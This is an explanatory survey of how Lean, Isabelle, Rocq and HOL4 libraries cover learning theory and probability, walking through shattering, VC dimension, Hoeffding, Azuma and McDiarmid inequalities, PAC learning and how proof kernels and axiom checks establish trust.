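# Proof assistant library coverage of learning theory, computability and provability logic

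## Proof assistants, their libraries and what counts as coverage

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of definitions and proofs written in a formal language. Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL4, HOL Light and Agda are among the best known. A definition or proof that has passed such a check is called a formalization. Mathematicians have formalized the Four Colour theorem in Rocq and a good deal of recent research in Lean, and AI systems now write in these languages too. For instance, according to *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), OpenAI released its long AI-generated proof of finite-time blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a Lean formalization.

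To write such a proof, according to *Growing mathlib*, a user imports the definitions and theorems they need from a library, states the new theorem, proves it, has the program check the proof, and shares the code so that others can import it. Stating a theorem may take only a line if the library already defines the notion it is about. Otherwise, someone must first define that notion and prove the routine facts that textbook writers take for granted. What the libraries contain therefore affects which results people and AI systems can check soon.

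Learning theory studies how much data a learner needs to predict well, computability theory studies what programs can compute, and provability logic studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Mathematical research on idealized agents, known as agent foundations, draws on all three. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, averages over every program that might have produced the data, so it needs both probability and computability theory. Reasoning about an agent that acts on proofs about its own behaviour involves Löb's theorem, the central result of provability logic. A gap in a library's coverage of one subject can therefore hold up a formalization even when the others are well covered.

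### What the kernel checks

Users have to trust only a small part of a proof assistant. In Lean, they mostly write proofs with tactics, commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases" that construct the detailed argument for them. A tactic can be complicated and full of bugs without doing much harm, because it only produces a proof term, an explicit record of each inference. A separate program, the kernel, checks that record against the rules of the logic. Anyone who doubts the kernel can use another one. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean ships with five kernels, some of them developed independently of the official one. Several outside checkers have also accepted all of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The exported file has 112 million lines, and one checker processed it in 63 seconds.

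The kernel checks that a definition is well formed, but it cannot check that the definition matches the idea its author had in mind. If someone defined "prime" to mean "odd", the kernel would accept correct theorems about odd numbers under that name. A reader has to judge whether a formal statement matches its informal counterpart (its statement fidelity).

A proof can also have holes. An author who has not yet proved something may write `sorry` in its place, and Lean then fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`, from which anything at all follows. This is handy while drafting. The danger lies further downstream, since a theorem can rest on a `sorry` several files away and still get the editor's double check mark. The command `#print axioms` exposes the problem by listing everything a theorem assumes, directly or through its dependencies. A complete proof normally shows at most three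 entries:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any nonempty type.
- `Quot.sound`: related elements become equal when one passes to a quotient.

Any other entry needs an explanation. An author can declare a hard lemma as an axiom and prove the rest from it, which leaves the development free of `sorry` but its main difficulty unproved. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* cautions that a false axiom undermines every proof that uses it. A project's theorems therefore count as proved only if it contains no `sorry` and adds no axioms.

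The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, so it recommends a stricter procedure for them. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then checks whether the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, including every definition it depends on. The tool can also check the proof with several kernels. The person who wrote the trusted statement must still make sure it means what they intended.

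### One definition and one theorem

Mathlib has a short definition from the border of combinatorics and learning theory. Here it is with one of its theorems, with some type annotations removed and the proof left out:

```lean
def Shatters (𝒜 : Finset (Finset α)) (s : Finset α) : Prop :=
  ∀ t ⊆ s, ∃ u ∈ 𝒜, s ∩ u = t

theorem Shatters.mono_right (h : t ⊆ s) (hs : 𝒜.Shatters s) :
    𝒜.Shatters t
```

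The first line gives the name `Shatters` and its two inputs, `𝒜` and `s`. `Finset α` is the type of finite sets of elements of `α`, which can be any type with decidable equality, so `𝒜` is a finite family of finite sets and `s` is a single finite set. `Prop` means that the output is a proposition, which one can prove or refute.

The second line requires that, for every subset `t` of `s`, the family has some member `u` whose intersection with `s` is exactly `t`. For example, the family ∅, {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} shatters {1}, because the intersection of {1} with ∅ is ∅ and its intersection with {1} is {1}. The family does not shatter {1, 2}, because no member contains 2 without also containing 1.

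In the theorem, `h` is the hypothesis that `t` is a subset of `s`, and `hs` is the hypothesis that the family shatters `s`. The conclusion, after the last colon, is that the family also shatters `t`. To prove this, let *r* be any subset of *t*. Then *r* is also a subset of *s*, so some *u* in the family satisfies *s* ∩ *u* = *r*. Intersecting both sides with *t* gives *t* ∩ *u* = *r*, as the definition of shattering requires.

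Learning theorists use shattering to measure how flexible a class of predictors is. A family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, and it is 1 for the family above. Mathlib also defines VC dimension and proves the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which limits how large a family of a given VC dimension can be.

### Core libraries, archives and separate projects

Mathlib is a core library, meaning a shared, reviewed and maintained collection that other work builds on. It began in 2017. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) reports about 140,000 lines of code in December 2019, and *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.9 million. The online dashboard *Technical Report* cites a count by Li and colleagues of 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in 7,563 modules in February 2026. In a November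 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, contributors who could not reproduce the official line count concluded that it probably included every file in the repository.

People review every change before it enters Mathlib. Anyone may comment on a proposal, experienced reviewers can recommend it, and one of about thirty maintainers makes the final decision. The proofs already compile by then, so the discussion is mostly about design, including whether a definition has a convenient form, fits the surrounding theory, or should be more general. About 1,500 proposals were open when Baanen and colleagues wrote. Ilin is concerned that strict human review limits Mathlib to linear growth and that the library still lacks much of what research mathematics needs. The maintainers keep human review because different designs for the same notion vary greatly in usability, which a kernel does not check. Contributors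 may use AI if they disclose it and can explain and justify the result.

The 2019 definition of a differentiable manifold illustrates the preference for generality, since its base field could be the real, complex or *p*-adic numbers. A general definition lets many users apply the same theorem, but having to work it out first can delay a notion that specialists need only in a simple form. The preference is not uniform, since the definition of shattering is restricted to finite families.

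Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) set out in *CSLib* to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, giving Lean a second shared library. In February 2026 they judged the existing base of computer science in Lean "quite limited". A notion in CSLib counts as having core-library coverage, just as one in Mathlib does, though users have to import it from a different library.

Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) resembles a journal. Named authors submit self-contained entries, referees review them, and maintenance continues after publication. *Sauer-Shelah Lemma* (Keskin, 2026) is a typical entry, defining shattering and proving the lemma in one document. The AFP held 4.8 million lines in 2025, more than Mathlib, but about half of its articles analyse or verify particular algorithms. Unlike Mathlib, it does not aim at one integrated theory, so an entry may use its own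 version of a notion that another entry has already defined.

Many Lean formalizations are in neither kind of collection. They are separate projects that import Mathlib but have their own repositories. Mathlib's contributors constantly rename, move and generalize its contents, so code written for one version may fail to compile with the next. A project therefore fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses. Its proofs remain correct, but it stays on those versions until someone updates it.

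Ilin measured how often upgrades break projects in Lean Pool, an archive in which AI agents collect finished projects and keep them all working with the same version of Mathlib. At one upgrade, 100 of its 143 projects stopped compiling. The next, a small step between two pre-releases of Lean 4.33.0, broke 19 of 145. The first pre-release of 4.34.0 broke only 3 of 148, but the move from there to the stable 4.34.0 broke 97 of 191. Agents repaired the failures, though some of the initial repairs needed follow-up work. Projects therefore break quickly, but by 2026 the damage was fairly easy to reverse if someone did the work. In September 2026 the archive contained 211 projects and 3.2 million lines, and AI had written the proofs outright in 102 of the projects. However, two projects in the same build can still use incompatible definitions of the same thing.

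### Grades of coverage

"Lean has VC dimension" could mean several things, with very different consequences for someone about to start a proof. The grades below separate them.

| Grade | What it means for a new proof |
|---|---|
| The definition is in a core library | One can state the theorem at once, but may have to prove the standard facts first |
| The main theorems are there too | One can import the theory and start on the new part |
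| They exist only in a separate project | One can use them after matching the project's versions, or after porting the code |
| They exist only in another proof assistant | They serve as a model to follow, since proofs do not simply carry over |
| Only a special case exists | It helps if the case fits; otherwise one must generalize the definition and prove the theorems again |
| Nothing was found | One begins with the definition |

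A notion can have more than one grade, as shattering does. In Mathlib its grade is "special case", because the definition and main lemma cover only finite families of finite sets. Learning theory usually needs more. For example, the class of rules that classify a real number as positive when it lies below some threshold has a VC dimension of only 1, but the type `Finset (Finset α)` excludes it because there are infinitely many such rules and each picks out an infinite set.

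By April 2026, the general version was available in a separate Lean project, the Formal Learning Theory Kernel (the name does not refer to the checking kernel). The project then contained 354 theorems in 21,522 lines, with no `sorry`. In its *VC Dimension and Shattering* file, a class is any collection of yes-or-no functions on any domain, and it shatters a finite set when every labelling of that set agrees with some function in the class. The project connects this definition to Mathlib's finite one so that it can reuse the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

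PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning had no finite version to extend, so the project had to write the definition itself, though it could take the probability measure on a sample of independent draws from Mathlib. A class is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough independent examples, will with high probability have a small error, whatever the distribution of the examples and whichever member of the class generated the labels. A slightly looser definition, which lets the distribution of the sample depend on the rule to be learned, would make every class on a finite domain learnable, according to the notes to the project's *PAC Learning Criteria*. Years earlier, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, had proved in Lean that one very simple class of classifiers is PAC learnable, which covers only a special case.

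Grades also go out of date, so a search that found nothing in January 2026 is weak evidence that a result was still missing in December. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) presented a Lean development in February to supply parts of learning theory that the library lacked, with AI agents constructing the detailed proofs. StatsMLlib, another library for statistics and learning theory, had 90 modules by August. By November, FormalSLT offered its own results on VC dimension. It was built on Lean 4.32.2, whereas the Formal Learning Theory Kernel had used a pre-release of 4.29.0 in April, so using theorems from both requires some porting.

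Searching for a theorem by name can mislead. In the Formal Learning Theory Kernel, the theorem `sauer_shelah` states only that a certain count has some upper bound, and the project's *PAC Learning Theorems* page marks it as trivially true. The informative version, `sauer_shelah_quantitative`, gives the polynomial bound and applies to finite domains.

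## Probability theory and concentration inequalities

Most theorems in learning theory bound the probability that a random sample misleads a learner, so their formalizations build on a library's probability theory. Many of these proofs use a concentration inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean. By mid-2026, Mathlib had general measure-theoretic foundations, the classical limit theorems, and the concentration inequalities of Hoeffding and Azuma. McDiarmid's inequality, which learning theorists need just as often, was available in separate Lean projects.

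### Measures, random variables and kernels

A probability space consists of a set Ω of outcomes, a σ-algebra on Ω, and a probability measure P. The σ-algebra is a collection of subsets of Ω, called events or measurable sets, that is closed under complements and countable unions. P assigns each event a number from 0 to 1 and assigns 1 to Ω, and the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. In Lean, Ω can be any type, `[MeasurableSpace Ω]` gives it a σ-algebra, and `[IsProbabilityMeasure P]` requires the measure P to have total mass 1.

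A random variable is a measurable function X from Ω to another measurable space, so "X lies in B" is an event for every measurable set B. The law of X is the measure that assigns to each B the probability of that event. In Lean, X is an ordinary function and its measurability is a separate hypothesis, whereas on paper the term "random variable" already implies it. In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025), Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues describe how tedious it is to supply that hypothesis repeatedly.

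Two random variables X and Y are independent if, for all measurable sets A and B, the probability that X lies in A and Y lies in B is the product of the two probabilities. The product of two probability measures assigns to each rectangle A × B the product of the measures of A and B, and an *n*-fold product describes *n* independent draws. Mathlib also has infinite products (`Measure.infinitePi`) for families of probability measures indexed by any type, including uncountable ones.

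A Markov kernel describes a random step whose distribution depends on where it starts. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) gives a toy example in which the weather is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. Formally, a Markov kernel κ assigns to each point *x* of one measurable space a probability measure κ(*x*) on another, such that κ(*x*)(B) is a measurable function of *x* for every measurable set B. Mathlib's definition allows any two measurable spaces.

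Kernels are more prominent in Mathlib than in most textbooks. The library defines independence relative to a kernel and obtains ordinary and conditional independence as special cases, so contributors prove each lemma once. This approach loses some generality because Mathlib defines conditional independence only when Ω is a standard Borel space, one whose σ-algebra comes from a complete, separable metric. Degenne notes that most spaces in applied mathematics are standard Borel.

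Mathlib defines conditional expectation without that restriction. Given a smaller σ-algebra G, which represents partial information, the conditional expectation of *f* is a G-measurable function with the same integral as *f* over every event in G. The values of *f* may lie in any Banach space (a complete normed vector space). On a standard Borel space, Mathlib can also combine the conditional probabilities of all events into a single kernel.

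The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Etienne Marion added to Mathlib, turns a sequence of kernels into one probability measure on infinite histories. Each kernel gives the distribution of the next step given everything so far, which suits a learner that chooses its queries one by one. In October 2025 Mathlib still lacked some connecting lemmas, such as the conditional independence statements that hold when every kernel depends only on the latest state. Degenne considers such lemmas necessary for formalizing the sequential algorithms used in machine learning.

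### Limit theorems and Brownian motion

A martingale is a sequence of random variables whose expected next value, given the past, equals the present value. Mathlib has discrete-time martingales and the theorem that they converge with probability 1 if their expected absolute values are bounded.

Mathlib also has the strong law of large numbers, under the name `strong_law_ae`. Averages of identically distributed, integrable variables converge to their mean with probability 1, and the variables need only be pairwise independent. A survey table in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) lists the laws of large numbers under Isabelle alone, so a result's absence from such a table is weak evidence that a library lacks it.

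The central limit theorem took longer to reach Mathlib. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Degenne called its absence "one of the most embarrassing gaps in our probability library". According to Reservoir's *clt* page, a separate project had a proof in June 2025 that still assumed Prokhorov's theorem, a compactness result about families of probability measures. A year later the full proof was in Mathlib. The version on Mathlib's documentation page *Central limit theorem* covers only one dimension. It applies to independent, identically distributed real variables with mean *m* and finite variance *v*. Subtracting *nm* from the sum of the first *n* variables and dividing by √*n* gives a quantity that converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance *v*.

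Brownian motion is a random continuous path whose values at any finitely many times are jointly Gaussian, with mean 0 and covariance min(*s*, *t*) between the values at times *s* and *t*. Most of the work is proving that such a process exists. Degenne and colleagues first combined the finite-dimensional distributions into one measure with Kolmogorov's extension theorem, then obtained continuous paths from the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem. As of December 1, 2025, some of their code was in Mathlib, and they were still moving the rest from their own repository. They had postponed proving that Brownian motion is a martingale, that it starts afresh at random stopping times, and that its paths are almost surely nowhere differentiable.

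### Sub-Gaussian variables and Hoeffding's inequality

The moment generating function of a real random variable X is E[exp(*t*X)], as a function of the real number *t*. X is sub-Gaussian with parameter *c* if this expectation is finite and at most exp(*ct*²/2) for every *t*. The bound is the moment generating function of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance *c*, and it forces X to have mean 0 too. Mathlib's definition, with a default argument removed, is:

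```lean
structure HasSubgaussianMGF (X : Ω → ℝ) (c : ℝ≥0) (μ : Measure Ω) : Prop where
  integrable_exp_mul : ∀ t : ℝ, Integrable (fun ω ↦ exp (t * X ω)) μ
  mgf_le : ∀ t : ℝ, mgf X μ t ≤ exp (c * t ^ 2 / 2)
```

The first condition is essential because Lean assigns the value 0 to the integral of a function that is not integrable. A Cauchy variable, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, would therefore satisfy the second condition trivially. Some authors give the parameter as σ and others as σ², according to lecture notes from UBC. Mathlib's `c` corresponds to σ², so confusing the two leads to a wrong bound.

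Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of bounded independent random variables strays far from its mean. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent with values between *a* and *b*, let Yᵢ = Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ], and let S be the sum of the Yᵢ. The proof, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents in much the same way, has four steps.

1. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a nonnegative variable Z reaches a level *z* > 0 by E[Z]/*z*. For any *t* > 0, S ≥ ε exactly when exp(*t*S) ≥ exp(*t*ε), so P(S ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−*t*ε) · E[exp(*t*S)].
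2. Since the Yᵢ are independent, E[exp(*t*S)] is the product of the *n* factors E[exp(*t*Yᵢ)].
3. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most exp(*t*²(*b* − *a*)²/8). Hence P(S ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−*t*ε + *nt*²(*b* − *a*)²/8).
4. This holds for every positive *t*, and *t* = 4ε/(*n*(*b* − *a*)²) makes the exponent smallest. The result is P(S ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/(*n*(*b* − *a*)²)).

To prove Hoeffding's lemma, let Y have mean 0 and values between *a* and *b*. (Subtracting the mean shifts the interval for Xᵢ without changing its length.) The exponential function is convex, so between *a* and *b* its graph lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Taking expectations gives E[exp(*t*Y)] ≤ (1 − *p*)exp(*ta*) + *p* exp(*tb*), where *p* = −*a*/(*b* − *a*). With *u* = *t*(*b* − *a*), the logarithm of the right-hand side is L(*u*) = −*pu* + log(1 − *p* + *p* exp(*u*)). Both L and its first derivative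 are 0 at *u* = 0. The second derivative of L has the form *q*(1 − *q*) with *q* between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, L(*u*) ≤ *u*²/8 = *t*²(*b* − *a*)²/8, which proves the lemma.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) and Mathlib both divide the argument into two facts: bounded variables are sub-Gaussian once centred, and a sum of independent sub-Gaussian variables is sub-Gaussian. The names below come from Mathlib's *Sub-Gaussian random variables* page, except `mgf_add`, which is on the *Moments and moment generating function* page.

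| Step | Theorem in Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Markov's inequality, for a sub-Gaussian variable and any *t* ≥ 0 | `Kernel.HasSubgaussianMGF.measure_ge_le_exp_add` |
| Product rule for two independent variables | `IndepFun.mgf_add` |
| Parameters of independent variables add up | `HasSubgaussianMGF.sum_of_iIndepFun` |
| Hoeffding's lemma, for a variable minus its mean | `hasSubgaussianMGF_of_mem_Icc` |
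| The bound after choosing *t* | `HasSubgaussianMGF.measure_ge_le` |
| Hoeffding's inequality for sub-Gaussian variables | `HasSubgaussianMGF.measure_sum_ge_le_of_iIndepFun` |

For bounded variables, a user combines the fourth and last rows. Variables in [0, 1] have parameter 1/4, so the probability that their average exceeds its mean by η or more is at most exp(−2*n*η²). Applying the same bound to the negated variables and adding the two gives 2exp(−2*n*η²) for an error in either direction. The probability of an error of 0.05 or more is therefore at most 0.05 if 2exp(−0.005*n*) ≤ 0.05, which requires *n* ≥ ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, or 738 samples.

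Learning theory usually needs the guarantee to hold for many predictors at once. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) has a Lean statement of this kind, built on Mathlib's definition. It bounds the probability that at least one variable in a finite family is large by multiplying the bound for a single variable by the size of the family. With 1,000 predictors, the calculation above gives 2,120 samples, fewer than three times as many as for one.

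Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, so it can require more samples than necessary. If each variable is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, gives the same guarantee with 79 samples as Hoeffding's does with 738. Mathlib's page on sub-Gaussian variables does not include Bernstein's inequality, but Isabelle and Rocq users have formalized it.

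### Azuma, McDiarmid and a lost factor of four

Mathlib's version of Azuma's inequality replaces independence with the condition that each new term Yᵢ is sub-Gaussian with parameter *c*ᵢ given the past. The probability that the sum reaches ε is then at most exp(−ε²/(2∑*c*ᵢ)), the same bound as for independent variables. Because the terms need not be independent, the theorem covers learners whose later data depend on their earlier choices. It assumes a standard Borel space because it uses the conditional expectation kernel. Degenne gave the theorem's Mathlib name in an August 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, but in January 2026 Mathlib deprecated that name in favor of one that differs by a single capital letter. An AI prover trained on older code could easily use the deprecated name.

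McDiarmid's inequality applies to functions other than sums, such as the largest gap between training error and true error over a class of predictors. Let *f* depend on independent variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and suppose changing only the *k*-th variable changes *f* by at most *c*ₖ. Then the probability that *f* exceeds its mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²/∑*c*ₖ²).

The textbook proof reveals the variables one at a time. Let Dₖ be the change in the conditional expectation of *f* when Xₖ becomes known. These changes add up to *f* − E[*f*], and each has mean 0 given the past, so Azuma's inequality applies once each Dₖ has a sub-Gaussian parameter. The easy way to get one is to note that Dₖ lies between −*c*ₖ and *c*ₖ, an interval of length 2*c*ₖ. Hoeffding's lemma then gives the parameter *c*ₖ², but the exponent in the final bound, exp(−ε²/(2∑*c*ₖ²)), is four times too small.

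Once the earlier variables are fixed, any two values of Xₖ give values of Dₖ that differ by at most *c*ₖ, so Dₖ lies in an interval of length *c*ₖ and its parameter is *c*ₖ²/4. This recovers the factor. However, the position of the interval depends on the earlier variables, and Mathlib's version of Hoeffding's lemma takes two fixed numbers as endpoints. A formal proof therefore needs extra work to handle the moving interval, and using a fixed one is easier.

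The FormalSLT project's mid-2026 notes, *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, record both versions. For the largest gap over a class of functions bounded by B, each *c*ₖ is 2B/*n*. The easy argument gives exp(−*n*ε²/(8B²)) and the sharp one gives exp(−*n*ε²/(2B²)). By then the project had moved most of its bounds, including those based on VC dimension, to the sharp constant, but one group of results still had the weaker one. Both are true theorems, so the kernel accepts either, and a reader has to compare the constants. In the earlier example, the weaker constant would raise the number of samples required from 738 to 2,952.

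FormalSLT's sharp version of McDiarmid's inequality required all the variables to have the same distribution, and its notes listed the general case as open. Sonoda and colleagues had already proved the inequality in Lean for independent variables with different distributions, with the sharp constant in their error bound. They found conditional expectation hard to compute with in Lean, so they integrated directly over the variables not yet revealed.

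### Conditions that paper proofs leave out

A set has a probability only if it is measurable, and paper proofs often take measurability for granted. But the supremum of a family of measurable functions can fail to be measurable. For example, let A be a non-measurable subset of [0, 1] under the uniform distribution. For each point *a* in A, let *f*ₐ(*x*) be 1 if *x* = *a* and 0 otherwise. Every *f*ₐ is measurable, but their supremum equals 1 exactly on A. "The supremum is at least 1" is therefore not an event, and a theorem about its probability would be meaningless.

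Mathlib proves that the supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable, so Sonoda and colleagues first proved their generalization bound for countable classes. They then extended it to families indexed by a parameter in a separable space, which has a countable dense subset. If the functions vary continuously with the parameter, the supremum over the dense subset equals the supremum over the whole family. They also had to prove that the expected values vary continuously, so they assumed a common bound on the functions and a further topological condition on the parameter space. They could not find this combination of conditions stated as a lemma in the standard textbooks. Similar conditions on classes of predictors also appear in PAC learning.

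Sonoda and colleagues also had to prove integrability again each time they rearranged an expression under an integral, and these routine proofs take up a large fraction of the lines in many lemmas.

### Isabelle, Rocq and HOL4

Isabelle had several of these results before Lean. *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin) describes a proof that is now in HOL-Probability, the probability library distributed with Isabelle. HOL-Probability also contains the Markov and Chebyshev inequalities and the Chernoff bounds. The AFP entry *Concentration Inequalities* (Karayel and Tan, 2026) adds more advanced results.

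| System | Core library | Archive or separate work |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Kernels and conditional distributions, strong law, central limit theorem, Hoeffding, Azuma | McDiarmid, Efron–Stein |
| Isabelle | Markov, Chebyshev, Chernoff, central limit theorem | Laws of large numbers, Bennett, Bernstein, Efron–Stein, McDiarmid, kernels |
| Rocq | Markov, Chebyshev | Kernels, Hoeffding, Bernstein |

The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of a function of independent variables. Zhang and colleagues formalized it in Lean and used it to prove a concentration inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian variables.

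In Rocq, the main library is MathComp-Analysis. According to Sonoda and colleagues, Rocq had only special cases of Hoeffding's inequality in the early 2020s, before Affeldt and colleagues formalized it together with Bernstein's inequality in 2025. Rocq's kernels include σ-finite kernels, which Mathlib lacked in October 2025. However, Degenne found that the kernel developments in Isabelle and Rocq, which are mostly used to give meaning to probabilistic programs, did not cover conditional distributions.

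HOL4 has a measure-theoretic probability library that includes laws of large numbers. Sonoda and colleagues list no concentration inequalities for HOL4, though their table is incomplete for Lean as well.

A concentration inequality may be a small part of the work in a new learning theory proof. Sonoda and colleagues, working in Lean, used Isabelle's existing version of McDiarmid's inequality to check the form of their own statement. They still had to prove the inequality in Lean and connect it to Mathlib's product measures, integrals and topology.

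## PAC learning and VC dimension

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a predictor chosen before the data arrive. A learner chooses its predictor afterwards, often from an infinite class, so it needs a guarantee that holds for every predictor in the class at once. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that such a guarantee exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. Mathlib has the combinatorial part of the proof, for finite families. Dhruv Gupta's Formal Learning Theory Kernel (April 2026), produced by an AI-driven proof search under human guidance, has a Lean proof of the whole theorem, subject to measurability conditions.

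### What it means to learn a class

Let *X* be a set of instances, such as real numbers or emails. A hypothesis is a function from *X* to {0, 1}, and a hypothesis class *H* is any set of hypotheses. A sample consists of instances drawn independently from an unknown distribution *D* on *X* and labeled by a target function *c*. The true error of a hypothesis *h* is the probability that *h*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*) when *x* is drawn from *D*. Its empirical error is the fraction of instances in the sample for which *h*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*).

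H is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a function *m*(ε, δ) with the following property. For all ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every target *c* in H, the learner, given at least *m*(ε, δ) labelled examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis with true error at most ε. The same learner and the same *m* must work for every D and *c*.

This is the realizable version, which assumes that the target belongs to H. The agnostic version drops that assumption and takes D to be a distribution on labelled instances, so the same instance can appear with different labels. The learner must then come within ε of the lowest true error that H allows.

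The Formal Learning Theory Kernel defines a learner as any function from samples to hypotheses, computable or not, so the theorem is only about how much data a learner needs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes with small VC dimension have no polynomial-time learner, a result Gupta credits to Kearns and Valiant.

### Intervals on a line

A class shatters a finite set of points if it produces every labelling of them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. For example, in the class of intervals on the real line, each hypothesis assigns 1 to the points inside its interval. For any two points, there are intervals that contain both, only the left one, only the right one, and neither, so the class shatters every pair. It cannot shatter three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle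 one, so its VC dimension is 2.

With 10 points, an interval picks out either none of them or a run of consecutive ones. There are 10 runs of a single point and 45 longer runs, one for each choice of two endpoints. Counting the empty case, intervals produce 56 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings.

The growth function Π(*m*) is the largest number of labellings that a class produces on *m* points. According to the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension *d* satisfies

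Π(*m*) ≤ C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *d*),

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* points from *m*. For *d* = 2 and *m* = 10 the right-hand side is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, so intervals meet the bound exactly. For fixed *d* the bound grows like a polynomial in *m*, whereas the number of possible labellings doubles with each new point.

Intervals are also easy to learn directly. The learner returns the smallest interval that contains all the positive examples, so it errs only near the two ends of the target interval. Its error can exceed ε only if the sample misses an end region of probability at least ε/2, which happens with probability at most 2(1 − ε/2)^*m*. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 72 examples are enough.

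### Decision stumps in Lean 3

Tassarotti and colleagues used an argument of this kind in their 2019 proof that decision stumps are PAC learnable. A stump labels a real number 1 if it is at or below some threshold and 0 otherwise. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) explains that the learner takes the largest example labelled 1 as its threshold.

On paper, the proof takes a few lines. One marks off a strip just below the true threshold with probability exactly ε, and the chance that every example misses it is at most (1 − ε)^*m*. However, if D concentrates on a few points, such a strip may not exist. The set of samples on which the learner succeeds must also be measurable, which requires proving that the learner's output depends measurably on its data. Tassarotti and colleagues kept these measurability proofs separate from the argument about what the learner does on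 a given sample.

Google's formal-ml, also in Lean 3, went on to VC dimension but still had one `sorry`, according to the Formal Learning Theory Kernel.

### The fundamental theorem, step by step

A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. MIT's lecture notes *Learnability and VC Dimension* list four more equivalent conditions, including agnostic PAC learnability. One half of the proof constructs a learner for a class with finite VC dimension, and the other shows that every learner fails when the dimension is infinite.

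Mathlib proves the Sauer–Shelah lemma through a stronger statement due to Pajor, that a finite family of sets shatters at least as many sets as it has members. If the VC dimension is *d*, every shattered set has at most *d* elements, so the family has no more members than there are sets of at most *d* elements. Lecture notes from TTIC use induction instead. The proof removes one point, counts the labellings of the rest, and adds the number of those that extend to the removed point in both ways. These last labellings have VC dimension at most *d* − 1, and Pascal's identity combines the two counts. Gupta needed the lemma for infinite classes on infinite domains. Mathlib's finite version is enough because such a class produces only finitely many labellings on any *m* points.

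Symmetrization replaces the true error, which depends on the hypothesis's values everywhere, with the error on a second sample. Infinitely many hypotheses can have different true errors, so one cannot simply add up their failure probabilities. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced an imaginary second sample of the same size, called the ghost sample. If some hypothesis has a true error at least ε above its error on the real sample, then by Hoeffding's inequality its error on the ghost sample is at least ε/2 above its error on the real one with probability at least 1/2, provided *m*ε² ≥ 2 ln 2. The probability that some hypothesis has a true error at least ε above its empirical error is therefore at most twice the probability that some hypothesis has an error on the ghost sample at least ε/2 above its error on the real one.

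The new event depends only on 2*m* points, where the class produces at most Π(2*m*) labellings. All the points come independently from D, so swapping the *i*-th real example with the *i*-th ghost example does not change their joint distribution. Fix the 2*m* points and make each swap with probability 1/2. For a given labelling, the difference between the two errors is now an average of *m* independent terms between −1 and 1 with mean 0. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it reaches ε/2 by exp(−*m*ε²/8). Adding this up over the labellings, and allowing for gaps in either direction, gives

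P(some *h* in H has a gap of at least ε) ≤ 4 Π(2*m*) exp(−*m*ε²/8).

Gupta proves this inequality in FLT_Proofs' *Symmetrization and Ghost Sample Infrastructure*, a file in the project's Lean code.

Uniform convergence follows because an exponential eventually grows faster than any polynomial. For large enough *m*, the right-hand side is below δ, and the required *m* is the same for every distribution. According to notes in FLT_Proofs' *Generalization Error, Sample/Query/Label Complexity, ERM*, the first Lean definition allowed the sample size to depend on the distribution and the target. Gupta strengthened the definition because PAC learnability did not follow from it.

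The learner uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns a hypothesis with the lowest empirical error. In the realizable case, the target has empirical error 0, so the returned hypothesis does too, and by uniform convergence its true error is at most ε. In the agnostic case, the proof applies uniform convergence with ε/2, so each hypothesis's true and empirical errors differ by at most ε/2. Since the returned hypothesis has empirical error no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class, its true error is at most ε above the best hypothesis's true error.

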